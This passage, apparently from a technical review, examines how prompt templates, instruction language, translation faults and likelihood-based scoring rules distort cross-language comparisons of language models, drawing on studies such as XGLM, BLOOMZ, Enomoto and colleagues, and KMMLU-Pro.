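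Averages over the grid split the 12.7-point Spanish lead into parts. Over the four templates, Chinese items score 3.5 points higher than Spanish ones. Over the four languages, the Chinese template scores 8.6 points lower than the Spanish one. The remaining 7.6 points in favor of Spanish are interaction: the Spanish template does unusually well with Spanish items, and the Chinese template does slightly worse with Chinese items than its average would predict. So 3.5 − 8.6 − 7.6 gives −12.7. With the English template for both languages, the 8.6 points cancel, but an interaction of 7.5 points in the other direction turns the 3.5 into 11.0. (With only one model, each part also includes the matching term for that model, so "template" here means T plus MT.)

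Across the zero-shot grid, the template accounts for 57 percent of the variation between the 16 scores, measured in squared deviations from their mean. The language of the items accounts for 9 percent, and the interaction between template and language, together with sampling error, accounts for the remaining 34 percent.

Noise from the items cannot explain the zero-shot reversal. With 400 items, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a difference between two scores and about 5 points for a change in that difference. The gap between Chinese and Spanish changed by 23.7 points, nearly five standard errors.

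With four demonstrations, Chinese led Spanish by 47.7 to 44.4 percent with the English template and trailed by 36.4 to 48.2 percent when each language had its own template. The gap changed by 15.1 points, about three standard errors, so the choice of template clearly mattered. But the Chinese lead with the English template was only 3.3 points, less than one standard error. The four-shot scores on these 400 items therefore show that the Spanish lead depends on the template, but they don't establish that the order of the languages really reverses.

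Lin and colleagues also compared the English template with human translations of it on the full development set of 2,490 items, six times as many as in the smaller experiment. In the zero-shot setting, Chinese scored higher than Spanish with the English template (45.0 versus 38.2 percent) but lower with the translated templates (34.1 versus 50.0 percent). The reversal persisted on the larger set, as one would expect if it comes from the templates. The result also answers a possible objection to the smaller experiment, that the native-written Chinese template might have scored low because its meaning differed from the English one. The translated Chinese template kept the English meaning and scored just as low.

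An interaction can distort a comparison even when neither template is better overall. On XCOPA, the test of causes and effects, XGLM's zero-shot scores were:

| Template | English items | Chinese items |
|---|---|---|
| English | 69.0 | 63.0 |
| Chinese | 63.0 | 69.0 |

Both templates average 66 percent, and so do English and Chinese, but an evaluator who used only one template would find a 6-point lead for that template's language. With each language's own template, there is no gap. The development set has just 100 items, so 6 points are well within the noise and the symmetry is partly luck, but the pattern illustrates what LT does. As in the Slovak study, a small average effect can hide such an interaction. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) varied the languages of the instruction, the content and the answer independently. It estimated the effect of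 using Spanish rather than English instructions at 0.011, with a 95 percent interval from −0.005 to 0.026, but Spanish instructions could still help with some content and hurt with other content.

XGLM is a base model from 2021, but large shifts of this kind also occur in instruction-tuned models from 2025. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models which emotion a described scene would evoke, with correct answers from native speakers of each language. On the 400 scenes per language that included an image, Gemma 3 27B scored 48.4 percent on English items with English prompts and 30.5 percent on Japanese items with Japanese prompts, a gap of 17.9 points. With English prompts it scored 44.1 percent on the Japanese items, which cuts the gap to 4.2 points. Arabic prompts gave 39.3 percent on the same Japanese items, so the model's familiarity with English cannot fully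 explain the difference, and something about the Japanese prompts also lowered the score.

### What counts as the same prompt

Using one template for all languages holds the text constant, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same text can set different tasks. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2024), in *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models*, examine the template of AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in African languages. The instruction and the subject name are in English, and the question and answer options are in the language being tested. For an Amharic item, the model has to follow English instructions, then switch to Amharic and from the Latin to the Ge'ez script in the middle of the prompt. It also has to read past a grammatical mistake in the English instruction. An English item in the same template requires no switching.

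Psychometrics, the theory of tests and measurement, has a formal condition for a fair comparison between groups. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests made for people, quotes it as

```
F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)
```

Here X is the score, ξ the ability and g the group. The distribution of scores must depend only on ability, not on group. For languages, this means that a model with equal ability in Amharic and English should get equal scores, apart from chance. A shared English template breaks this condition if switching between languages lowers the model's score. The drop could also differ between, say, Dutch and Amharic, which would distort even a comparison that excludes English.

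Poelman and de Lhoneux recommend prompts written natively in the language being tested, or prompts that mix languages as bilingual speakers naturally do. This removes the artificial switching but brings back T, the general quality of the template, as a source of false differences. Chinese and Spanish templates written by different people may not be equally good. In the XGLM grid, the Chinese template scored close to chance even with English items. Someone who saw only its result on Chinese items would have blamed the model's ability in Chinese.

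*AfriSyCo* (2026) measures how readily models adopt an answer that the prompt endorses, using content in African languages. For Qwen3-8B, a native paraphrase of the prompt in Twi, a language of Ghana, lowered the rate from 34 of 48 cases (70.8 percent) to 2 (4.2 percent). The paper concludes that the wording is part of what such a test measures. An evaluator who compared only one of the two Twi prompts with an English one could have reported very different gaps between the languages, depending on which Twi prompt they used.

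Rules about what must stay constant between prompts help exclude the worst mismatches. Messing requires that prompt variants share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning requested and the scoring method. By this standard, an English prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a Norwegian prompt that asks for a direct answer would not be variants of the same prompt. But the XGLM templates arguably meet all these requirements and still produced a 15-point difference on the Chinese items.

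Survey researchers have the same problem when they question people in several countries. The University of Michigan's *Advantages and Constraints on Different Approaches to Question Design* compares the main solutions. Translating one questionnaire allows question-by-question comparison, but the questions may fit some populations poorly. Writing different questions for each population fits each one better, but makes such comparisons harder to justify. In a third approach, decentering, researchers develop both versions together and change or remove whatever causes trouble in either language. This keeps one language from dominating, but it takes a lot of work, becomes impractical beyond a handful of languages, and can leave questions that matter little to anyone. Enomoto and colleagues used a broadly similar procedure when they fixed a list of required content before producing an instruction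 in each language.

The right prompt depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. Poelman and de Lhoneux distinguish between English as an interface, used to get the model to perform a task, and English as a natural language that the model is supposed to understand. If the question is how well a chatbot serves people who write only in Chinese, their instructions are part of the task, and a model that fails to follow ordinary Chinese instructions has a real weakness. But if the question is whether the model can draw inferences from Chinese sentences, the same failure hides the ability being tested. Even in the first case, one template poorly represents the many ways Chinese speakers might phrase a request.

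Test items raise the same problem as templates, because translation can make some of them easier or harder. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) estimated the difficulty of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages from the answers of 102 models. The rank correlation between the difficulties was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu. To find the problems responsible, they used those with the most stable difficulty as anchors, subtracted each language's overall difficulty, and looked for problems whose difficulty still shifted. This method can find a badly translated item but not a badly chosen template, because a template surrounds every item, including the anchors, and subtracting the language's overall difficulty also removes the part of the template's effect that all items share.

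### When a shared template is enough

For a comparison of languages, a shared template is enough if its effect is the same in all of them, so that LT and MLT cancel along with T. The smallest test of this takes two templates, two languages and the same items:

(English with template 1 − English with template 2) − (Norwegian with template 1 − Norwegian with template 2)

Changing the template should shift scores by about the same amount in each language, but for XGLM it often doesn't. Replacing the Spanish template with the English one raised the zero-shot score on Chinese items by 3.7 points and lowered it on Spanish items by 8.7. The difference between these two changes is 12.4 points, with a standard error of about 5.

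Ruling out a small interaction takes many items. For scores near 50 percent with independent errors, the standard error of this double difference is about 100/√n points, where n is the number of items, or 5 points with 400 items and 1 point with 10,000. The true standard error is usually somewhat smaller because the same items appear with both templates and their errors overlap. Even so, a few hundred items cannot show that an interaction is below 2 points.

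Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, ran a test of this kind on eight models. Their benchmark has 943 items each in English and Mandarin Chinese about what speakers mean beyond their literal words. They used three wordings of each prompting method, each in English and Chinese. They found no sign that the effect of the wording differed between the languages (p = 0.75), so they treated it as an additive term. With plain prompts, the average accuracies of the three wordings were within 0.26 points of each other.

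This is good evidence that minor rewording did not create the language differences in their results, but the test covers a narrow range of templates. One begins "You will read short stories" and another "Here is a short story". The Chinese items used Chinese versions of the templates, so the test compares Chinese wordings with one another and cannot show whether all three suit the models less well than the English ones. A p-value of 0.75 also does not prove equality, which would require a confidence interval for the interaction that is narrow compared with the language gap. When the prompts asked the models to reason before answering, the averages differed by 1.5 to 1.6 points between wordings, an effect that disappeared when Cao and colleagues pooled all the methods.

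Whether a template affects languages equally also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Cao and colleagues used logistic regression, which measures effects on the odds of a correct answer. In the invented test described earlier, a poor template had the same effect on the odds of using knowledge in every language, yet the gap between the best-known language and the middle one grew from 20 to 25 percentage points. A template can therefore pass a test for equal effects on the odds and still change the language gap in percentage points.

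The main cross-language finding of Cao and colleagues is a difference between models. From English to Chinese, the average score of Llama 3.3 70B fell by 12.4 points, while that of Qwen3-32B, from a Chinese developer, rose by 4.1, a difference of 16.6 points. Any effect of the template on a language that is the same for both models cancels in this comparison. The MT and MLT terms remain because the English and Chinese prompts are separate, but Cao and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of wording depended on where a model came from (p = 0.36). The wording effects they measured are also far too small to produce a 16.6-point difference. It is unclear from this design whether Llama had trouble with the Chinese stories or the Chinese instructions. Running the Chinese items again with the English instructions would help to separate the two.

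## English instructions, native instructions and translated instructions

For several years, the usual advice for testing a multilingual model was to write the instruction in English, whatever the language of the test items. Poelman and de Lhoneux cite six papers from 2022 to 2024 that found higher scores this way, including the XGLM paper, and add that there are many more. Later experiments suggest that some of the English advantage came from the prompts developers had used in training, and some from comparing a good English template with a poor translation of it.

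### BLOOMZ and the language of its training prompts

The best-known early figures come from BLOOMZ, which Muennighoff and colleagues tuned on data in 46 languages with English-only prompts. They tested it on XNLI, which was not in the tuning data, using five randomly chosen English templates and human translations of the same templates. BLOOMZ averaged 53.58 percent with the English templates and 41.13 percent with the translations. Since chance is 33.3 percent, translating the templates removed about 60 percent of the model's margin above guessing.

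The researchers then tuned a second version, BLOOMZ-MT. For this version, they machine-translated the prompts of each single-language dataset into the language of that dataset. BLOOMZ-MT scored 49.74 percent with the English templates and 45.55 percent with the human-translated ones, so the gap fell from 12.5 points to 4.2. (The table in the paper prints slightly different scores, which put the two gaps at 12.6 and 5.1 points.)

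Both versions started from the same base model and were evaluated on the same test, so the narrowing must come from the training prompts. Much of the original gap therefore reflected which template languages BLOOMZ was trained on. An evaluator who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that BLOOMZ followed instructions in other languages poorly because it was weak in those languages. However, nearly half of the narrowing came from a lower score with English templates, which Muennighoff and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of English prompts in the tuning data.

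The same change had a different effect on mT0, another model family in the paper. Training the 13-billion-parameter mT0 on translated prompts raised its XNLI score with both kinds of template, but the gap between them grew slightly, from 3.3 to 4.4 points. The language of the training prompts therefore can't explain mT0's small gap, although it can explain most of the larger gap in the other model.

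The large gap was also specific to XNLI. Machine-translated templates lowered BLOOMZ's score by 15.4 points there, but by only 2.5 points on XCOPA, 0.8 on a test of choosing a story's ending and 1.6 on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. One likely reason is that XNLI's label words are part of the template, so translating the template also changes the possible answers. In the other three tests, the possible answers come from the test item and stay in its language. The 12-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much a non-English template lowers scores in general.

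### What the English templates were compared with

Many early comparisons tested an English template against a translation of it, so a low score in the other language could come from the translation. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) tested seven models from the XGLM and LLaMA families on items in their original language and on the model's own English translations of those items. Every model's average score was higher when it translated first, by between 0.3 and 3.5 points.

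The template changed along with the item, though. The English versions of the items used handcrafted English templates, while the original items used Google translations of those templates wherever no ready-made ones existed. Etxaniz and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ideal, because translated prompts are generally worse than native ones.

The tests differ in how much text the template adds, so comparing them gives a rough check on how much this mattered. The table shows the gain from translating first, averaged over the seven models and calculated from the published scores.

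| Test | Words that the template adds | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze (choose a story's ending) | None | 1.0 points |
| XCOPA (choose a cause or effect) | "because" or "therefore" | 1.9 points |
| PAWS-X (decide whether two sentences are paraphrases) | "right?" with Yes or No | 2.7 points |
| XNLI (classify the relation between two sentences) | "right?" with Yes, Also or No | 3.8 points |

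The gain was smallest where there was no template text to translate and largest where there was the most. This suggests that the translated templates caused some of the difference, but does not establish it, because the tests also cover different tasks and languages.

*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2024) includes a cleaner comparison that changes only the language of the instruction and keeps the items in their original language. It uses six benchmarks covering 24 languages. The table gives the average scores over the benchmarks.

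| Model | Languages | Native instruction | English instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | High-resource | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Low-resource | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | High-resource | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Low-resource | 29.5 | 35.2 |

English instructions were about 5 points better in every row. The largest difference for ChatGPT was again on XNLI, at 13.2 points for low-resource languages. On MKQA, a set of open questions, ChatGPT scored 3.1 points higher with native instructions in low-resource languages.

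Most of these benchmarks began as English tests, and Liu and colleagues point out that translated test sets lack much of what is specific to each language and culture. An English instruction may suit items that still follow English phrasing better than it suits items originally written in Korean or Swahili.

### Instructions written separately in each language

Enomoto and colleagues tried to avoid translation in both the instructions and the test data. GPT-4 drafted an instruction in each language, and native speakers polished it. These instructions are not strictly native-written, but nobody translated them from English. For comparison, Enomoto and colleagues also machine-translated the English instructions.

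They chose test sets whose authors had collected the texts in the language being tested. There were three tasks:

- In lexical simplification, the model replaces a given word in a sentence with a simpler synonym. The languages were German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese.
- In reading comprehension, the model copies the answer to a question from a passage, and the answer has to match the reference exactly. This task added Indonesian and Korean.
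- In review classification, the model decides whether a customer's review is positive or negative, in the same seven languages. The researchers ran it with English label words and again with label words in the language of the review.

The main experiment tested three instruction-tuned open models with no demonstrations in the prompt: a multilingual version of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B. Mistral Nemo did not take the Indonesian tests. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and macro-F1 for the third, averaged over the languages.

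| Task | Instruction | Llama 3 | Qwen2 | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical simplification | English | 27.0 | 44.4 | 48.7 |
| | Written separately | 28.3 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| | Machine-translated | 23.3 | 40.6 | 46.1 |
| Reading comprehension | English | 25.5 | 32.3 | 39.5 |
| | Written separately | 20.1 | 22.2 | 31.5 |
| | Machine-translated | 18.0 | 18.5 | 32.9 |
| Reviews, English label words | English | 87.7 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
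| | Written separately | 77.6 | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| | Machine-translated | 84.0 | 88.8 | 79.1 |
| Reviews, label words in the review's language | English | 66.7 | 86.5 | 65.3 |
| | Written separately | 70.1 | 89.5 | 65.5 |
| | Machine-translated | 69.2 | 81.6 | 61.2 |

On lexical simplification, all three models score 2.6 to 3.7 points higher with English instructions than with machine-translated ones, but 1.4 to 4.1 points lower than with instructions written separately in each language. A study that tested only translated instructions would therefore have wrongly concluded that English instructions work better than non-English ones. The advantage of the separately written instructions is modest, however, and for Qwen2 most of it came from French.

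Models scored 5 to 10 points higher on reading comprehension with English instructions, so poor translation can't be the whole explanation for that task. They may still have understood the passages equally well with both instructions. The instructions asked for only the answer, and exact matching marks an answer wrong if it contains any extra word. When the instructions were in the test language, 47 to 61 percent of replies contained text that was not in the passage, compared with 27 to 46 percent when they were in English. The models followed the English request for a bare answer more reliably, which matters to users but isn't a difference in reading ability.

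The Korean results also show that careful preparation doesn't guarantee a good template. Aya Expanse 8B, tested as an additional model, answered 59.4 percent of the Korean questions correctly with the English instruction, 46.7 percent with the machine-translated Korean one and only 12.7 percent with the polished Korean one. The wording of the polished instruction must have caused most of that drop, since the other Korean instruction worked far better. Leaving Korean out reduces the English lead from 5.4 to 2.4 points for Llama 3, from 10.1 to 6.3 for Qwen2 and from 8.0 to 5.4 for Mistral Nemo.

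In review classification, instructions tended to work better when they matched the language of the label words. With "good" and "bad" as label words, English instructions raised scores by about 10 points for Llama 3 and 9 for Mistral Nemo and made no difference for Qwen2. With label words in the language of the reviews, the separately written instructions raised scores by about 3 points for Llama 3 and Qwen2 and by almost nothing for Mistral Nemo.

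Base models did not follow this pattern. With English label words, they tended to do better when the instruction was in the language of the reviews, because English instructions led them to answer "good" far too often. On the Japanese reviews, the base version of Llama 3 scored 39.4 with the English instruction and 82.6 with the Japanese one. A rule about instruction language that holds for chat models may therefore not hold for their base models.

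In both tasks that required the models to write an answer, English instructions more often led to a reply in the wrong language. Qwen2, for example, answered a Spanish question with the Chinese for "five hours" instead of "cinco horas". The rate of wrong-language replies differed by at most 3 percentage points, so it could offset only a small part of the English lead on reading comprehension.

### What translation can do to a template

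The machine-translated instructions for lexical simplification did badly largely because they did not specify how many synonyms to give. The English instruction contains the phrase "a simpler Japanese synonym", but Japanese has no articles, so the "a" was lost in translation. The models often listed several synonyms, such as five for the word for a patrol car, and were marked wrong. Qwen2's accuracy on the Japanese items was 26.7 percent with the English instruction, 4.7 percent with its machine translation, and 26.5 percent with a separately written Japanese instruction that included the word for "one".

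This fault in one language changed the average over all five. When Japanese is excluded, Qwen2 and Mistral Nemo score slightly higher with the machine-translated instructions than with the English ones (by 0.8 and 0.2 points), and only Llama 3 still does better with English (by 2.4 points).

Translation can also make an instruction confusing without removing anything from it. Enomoto and colleagues machine-translated a published English instruction that twice uses the word "alternative" for an answer option. The Japanese version renders it first as "option" and then as "substitute plan", so a reader might think they are different things. Some oddities remain even after human polishing. The study's German instruction for lexical simplification addresses the reader formally in its first sentence and informally in the next, and the Spanish one does the reverse, though a person would still understand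 both. The study did not test such inconsistencies separately, so their effect on a model's score is unknown.

A further problem arises where the fixed text meets the slots. English words rarely change form, so almost any noun fits into an English slot. In many other languages, the form of a word depends on its role in the sentence and on the words around it. Take this invented template for product reviews, with "useful" and "useless" as the label words:

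```
The customer found the {product} {label}.
```

The table shows what happens when software puts the dictionary forms of "lamp" and "useful" into the Russian and Turkish translations.

| Language | Filled by software | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| English | The customer found the lamp useful. | The customer found the lamp useful. |
| Russian | Покупатель счёл лампа полезный. | Покупатель счёл лампу полезной. |
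| Turkish | Müşteri lamba kullanışlı buldu. | Müşteri lambayı kullanışlı buldu. |

In Russian, the word for "lamp" has to be in the accusative case because it is the object of the verb. The adjective's ending has to fit both the construction and the feminine gender of "lamp", so it would be different for "suitcase", which is masculine. If the evaluator compares the probabilities of the two label words in their dictionary forms, both are ungrammatical here, and the result depends partly on which grammatical error the model assigns the higher probability.

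The Turkish sentence also lacks a case ending, and word order is a problem because Turkish puts the verb at the end. An English prompt that stops after "lamp" already contains the verb "found", so a judgment such as "useful" is a natural next word. A Turkish prompt that stops at the same slot contains only the customer and the lamp, so the next word could just as well be "bought". The evaluator would have to compare whole sentences, as Lin and colleagues did, or rewrite the template.

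A simple way to avoid these problems is to keep the slots out of running sentences. Most of Enomoto and colleagues' slots follow a heading and a colon, as in "Satz: {sentence}" in German, so the inserted text doesn't have to agree grammatically with anything. Their English instruction has a slot for the language's name in the middle of a sentence, but in the German version they wrote the adjective out with its correct ending.

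None of these studies measures how much template faults lower scores in general, but recent work has estimated the effect of faults in test items. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined machine translations of five English benchmarks into 20 European languages. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with translation errors, after accounting for problems in the English original and for whether the model could answer the English version. In one such error, the answer "Wrong" to a question about morality became "Faux" in French, which means factually false.

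A translation error in a template would affect the whole test, whereas one in a test item affects only that item. Thellmann and colleagues found that translation errors mainly changed absolute scores and had little effect on model rankings. This is more reassuring for comparing models within one language than for comparing results across languages.

### Translating only parts of the prompt

An evaluator can choose the language of the test item, the demonstrations and the answer separately from that of the instruction. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) varied all four between English and the original language of the data, which gives 8 combinations without demonstrations and 16 with them. They tested most of their tasks in all 24 combinations, using 250 items per language. The study covered 35 languages and used GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mixtral and a small version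 of BLOOMZ-MT.

The language of the input text mattered most, but only for some tasks. GPT-3.5 scored higher in question answering and in finding names of people and places when this text stayed in its original language. The average correlation between using the original language and the score was 0.33 for question answering, 0.32 for finding names, and 0.05 for summarization and natural language inference.

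Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. In the first two tasks, the model has to copy words from the text, and its score depends on whether they match the reference answer. If machine translation turns the text into English and the answer back into the original language, a correct answer can end up worded differently and lose points. Keeping the text in its original language avoids this, regardless of how well the model understands that language.

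The language of the instruction had a weaker effect. Mondshine and colleagues report a slight preference for English but no other strong pattern. Their correlations for natural language inference were close to zero in nearly every language, whereas the XNLI gaps described above for BLOOMZ and ChatGPT were large. But for summaries in Azerbaijani, Nepali, Persian and Uzbek, correlations between 0.30 and 0.42 clearly favored English instructions.

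The paper's main claim is that translating selected parts of the prompt works better than leaving everything in the original language or translating everything into English. It reports an improvement over the all-English prompt for 92 percent of languages and over the all-original prompt for 90 percent. However, those figures compare the best of up to 24 combinations with two fixed ones, and the best of many scores is likely to beat any particular one even if no combination is really better.

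This effect can be estimated for natural language inference, which had 12 combinations. With 250 items and an accuracy of 65 percent, a score has a standard error of 3 points. If 12 equally good combinations had independent errors, the highest score would average about 5 points above their true accuracy. The real figure is lower because all the combinations use the same items. Even so, for 7 of the 11 languages the best combination beat the all-English prompt by only about 2 to 5 points, so much of that improvement could be luck. The gains in question answering for languages such as Malayalam and Telugu are far too large to explain this way. To show that selective translation helps in general, one would choose the combination using some of the items and measure its advantage on the rest.

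BLOOMZ-MT, which was trained on both English and translated prompts, did best when everything was in one language: English for natural language inference and summarization, and the original language for question answering and named entity recognition.

### Questions about local knowledge, and the Korean exams

Translating a whole question into English can also remove information needed to answer it. Liu and colleagues give the example of an exam question about a Swahili proverb, which is very hard to answer from an English translation. They conclude that prompting in the native language tends to work better for questions about culture, particularly with models not trained mainly on English.

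Their test on real requests to ChatGPT suggests the same for stronger models. They took up to 100 requests in each of 10 languages and gave each model both the original and an English translation, then translated the reply to the English version back. GPT-4o judged the replies. For ChatGPT, the originals won more often in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while the results for low-resource languages varied. For Llama 2 70B, the translations won in all 10 languages. Because they translated the entire request, these results provide little evidence about which language is best for an instruction when the test item is left untranslated.

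*From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares an English instruction with its Korean translation, using the same Korean-language exam questions for both. KMMLU-Redux has 2,587 questions from technical qualification exams, and KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 from licensing exams for professions such as law, accounting and medicine. Many of the questions depend on Korean law or practice. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 11 models in the comparison.

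| Model | Redux, English instruction | Redux, Korean instruction | Pro, English instruction | Pro, Korean instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75.8 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.5 | 75.1 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 67.3 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.6 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | 28.7 |

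Switching the instruction from English to Korean changed the scores of five of the 11 models, including o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, by less than 1.3 points on both tests. Llama 4 Scout lost 22 points on one test and 29 on the other. Scout and QwQ 32B had almost the same score on Redux with the English instruction, but QwQ led by nearly 18 points with the Korean one.

The Llama 4 results probably overstate the models' trouble with Korean. Hong and colleagues report that both Llama 4 models ended their replies with "The best answer is", even when the instruction was in Korean and told them to put the answer after the Korean word for "correct answer". The marking program for the Korean condition searched for that Korean word, so it may have missed correct answers that the models gave in English. Reading a sample of the replies marked wrong, or accepting either phrase in both conditions, could check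 this.

The two instructions also differ slightly in content. The English one specifies the format of the reply's last line, while the Korean one requires only that the final answer come after the Korean word. This is the same kind of loss as in the Japanese synonym task, and here it concerns the line that the marking program needs.

The table also can't show how often English instructions are better, because it includes only models that had a higher average with them. Hong and colleagues used Korean instructions by default, tried both languages for models that seemed to do worse with Korean, and reported whichever gave the higher average. Because this selection favors English, the small differences for five of the models are more striking.

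Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. In the emotion study described earlier, GPT-6 Luna's scores did not change when the instructions switched to the language of the texts. But *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models grading other models' answers agreed better with reference judgments when their instructions stayed in English. English instructions therefore still help in some cases, but evaluators can no longer assume they will for a new model or task.

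### What a score with English instructions measures

The higher scores that English instructions sometimes give may not be more useful. Poelman and de Lhoneux argue that researchers often use English to get a model's best performance, then describe the result as a measure of how well it understands another language. They use the term "mixed-prompt" for a prompt that places English around text in another language. One of their examples is a news classification test in 205 languages. For a Turkish item, the prompt is "The topic of the news", followed by a Turkish sentence, then "is" and an English topic word such as "entertainment". Hardly any bilingual speaker would mix the two languages this way.

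One defense of such prompts is that English works only as a kind of programming language that tells the system what to do. Poelman and de Lhoneux reply that programming keywords are arbitrary. The word "while" could be "mientras" or a random string of letters, and the program would run the same way. But a model's answers change with the wording of a prompt, and the meaning of the English words can help the model with the rest of the prompt. The score then partly reflects the model's ability to read English and connect it with the other language.

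They also point out that if a system works only with English instructions, its users have to write English too. A low score with native instructions shows developers a problem that an English template would hide. Their examples show that natural alternatives exist even for translation tasks. For a Dutch speaker who wants to understand a German phrase, they suggest the Dutch for "What does this mean in Dutch?" with the German phrase in quotation marks, instead of an English command to translate from German to Dutch.

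The strongest argument for English instructions is that they keep the task description constant, so a difference between Korean and Swahili scores can't come from one translator having done a better job than another. The results in this section support this argument. A missing word for "one" lowered Qwen2's score on Japanese items by 22 points, and Aya Expanse did far worse with a polished Korean instruction than with a machine translation.

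The same English prompt can still be harder for one model than for another. BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-MT were tested with the same English templates, but their scores differed by almost 4 points because they were trained on different data. Some researchers also choose English to get higher scores, which has little to do with fair comparison. Hendy and colleagues (2023), whom Poelman and de Lhoneux quote, kept one English format in their translation tests partly so that the models could benefit from their instruction tuning, which is a sensible way to get good translations.

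Each kind of template therefore answers a slightly different question:

| Template | What the score measures | What else can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| English, with the item in the test language | How well the model handles content in the test language when it gets the task in English | Practice with English prompts, and switching between languages or scripts |
| Native-written | How well the model serves someone who writes only the test language | The quality and content of the particular template |
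| Translated from English | How well the model follows a translation of the English request | Lost content, unnatural wording and grammatical errors around the slots |
| English, with the item translated into English too | How well the model does the task in English | Errors in the translated items, and lost cultural content |

The choice between English and native-written instructions depends on whether the evaluator also wants to measure how well a model follows instructions in the test language. A translated template is not an especially good choice in either case. Its main advantage is its low cost, and a speaker of the language can at least check it for the faults described above.

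If English and native instructions give very different scores, the evaluator can help locate the cause by putting the native instruction around English items. Suppose Llama 4 Scout took an English exam with the Korean instruction and again lost more than 20 points. Korean exam questions could not have caused the loss, because the prompt would contain none. The evaluator would then check the Korean instruction and the program that marks the replies.

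## Answer options, label words and scoring rules

After choosing an instruction, the evaluator needs a rule for turning the model's probabilities or its reply into a score. The rule depends on the text of the possible answers, which changes with the language.

### One question in three formats

Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?" and the options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and argon. Each of the three formats puts the question first and "Answer:" last.

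| Format | Text between the question and "Answer:" | Continuations the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | None | oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, argon |
| Multiple-choice | The four gases, labeled A to D | A, B, C, D |
| Hybrid | The four gases, without letters | oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, argon |

The cloze format requires the least of the model, which only has to continue a text. But the model doesn't see the options, so it may give much of its probability to a good answer that isn't among them, such as "CO2". In the multiple-choice format, all the continuations are single letters, so their length and wording no longer matter, but the model has to connect each gas with its letter. The hybrid format shows the options without requiring the model to match them to letters, but the continuations again differ in length.

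### From probabilities to a chosen answer

For an answer a made up of the tokens t1 to tn, and a prompt x, the log-likelihood is

```
ℓ(a) = log P(t1 | x) + log P(t2 | x, t1) + ... + log P(tn | x, t1, ..., tn−1)
```

Qian and colleagues, a group at the University of Oslo, compare three scores based on it:

```
raw score                          = ℓ(a)
per-character score                = ℓ(a) / number of characters in a
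pointwise mutual information (PMI) = ℓ(a) − log P(a)
```

Dividing the raw score by answer length is meant to offset the score's bias against long answers. PMI subtracts the answer's log-probability without the prompt from its log-probability with the prompt. This measures how much the prompt raises the answer's probability, so a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

With the invented numbers below, each rule chooses a different gas. The highest score under each rule is in bold.

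| Answer | Raw score ℓ(a) | Characters | log P(a) | Per-character score | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | **−3.0** | 6 | −9.0 | −0.50 | 6.0 |
| carbon dioxide | −4.2 | 14 | −11.0 | **−0.30** | 6.8 |
| nitrogen | −4.8 | 8 | −10.5 | −0.60 | 5.7 |
| argon | −6.5 | 5 | −14.0 | −1.30 | **7.5** |

Only the per-character score gives the correct answer, carbon dioxide. PMI overcorrects here because "argon" is so rare in ordinary text that any question about gases makes it much more likely, even when it is a poor answer.

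The evaluator also has to choose a metric. If s is an option's score under one of these rules and s* is the score of the correct option, the three metrics in the Oslo study are

```
accuracy                = 1 if s* is the highest score, otherwise 0
conditional probability = exp(s*) / sum of exp(s) over all options
answer probability      = exp(s*)
```

Accuracy gives a model no credit when the correct answer ranks a close second. The other two metrics rise gradually as the correct answer becomes more probable.

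### The same rule in another language

When scores are divided by length, a translation can change which option wins if it changes the options' lengths relative to each other. If it made every option twice as long, all the scores would halve and the same option would still win. In the next table, the raw scores stay at −3.0 for oxygen and −4.2 for carbon dioxide, and only the words change.

| Language | Oxygen | Carbon dioxide | Per-character scores | Higher score |
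|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | oxygen (6 characters) | carbon dioxide (14) | −0.50 and −0.30 | Carbon dioxide |
| German | Sauerstoff (10) | Kohlendioxid (12) | −0.30 and −0.35 | Oxygen |
| Chinese | 氧气 (2) | 二氧化碳 (4) | −1.50 and −1.05 | Carbon dioxide |

The model now gets the question wrong in German because the German word for oxygen is long. If the translator had used the longer German name for carbon dioxide, Kohlenstoffdioxid (17 characters), and the raw score had stayed the same, the model would have been right. In practice the raw scores would change too, but the example shows that the rule can favor different answers in different languages.

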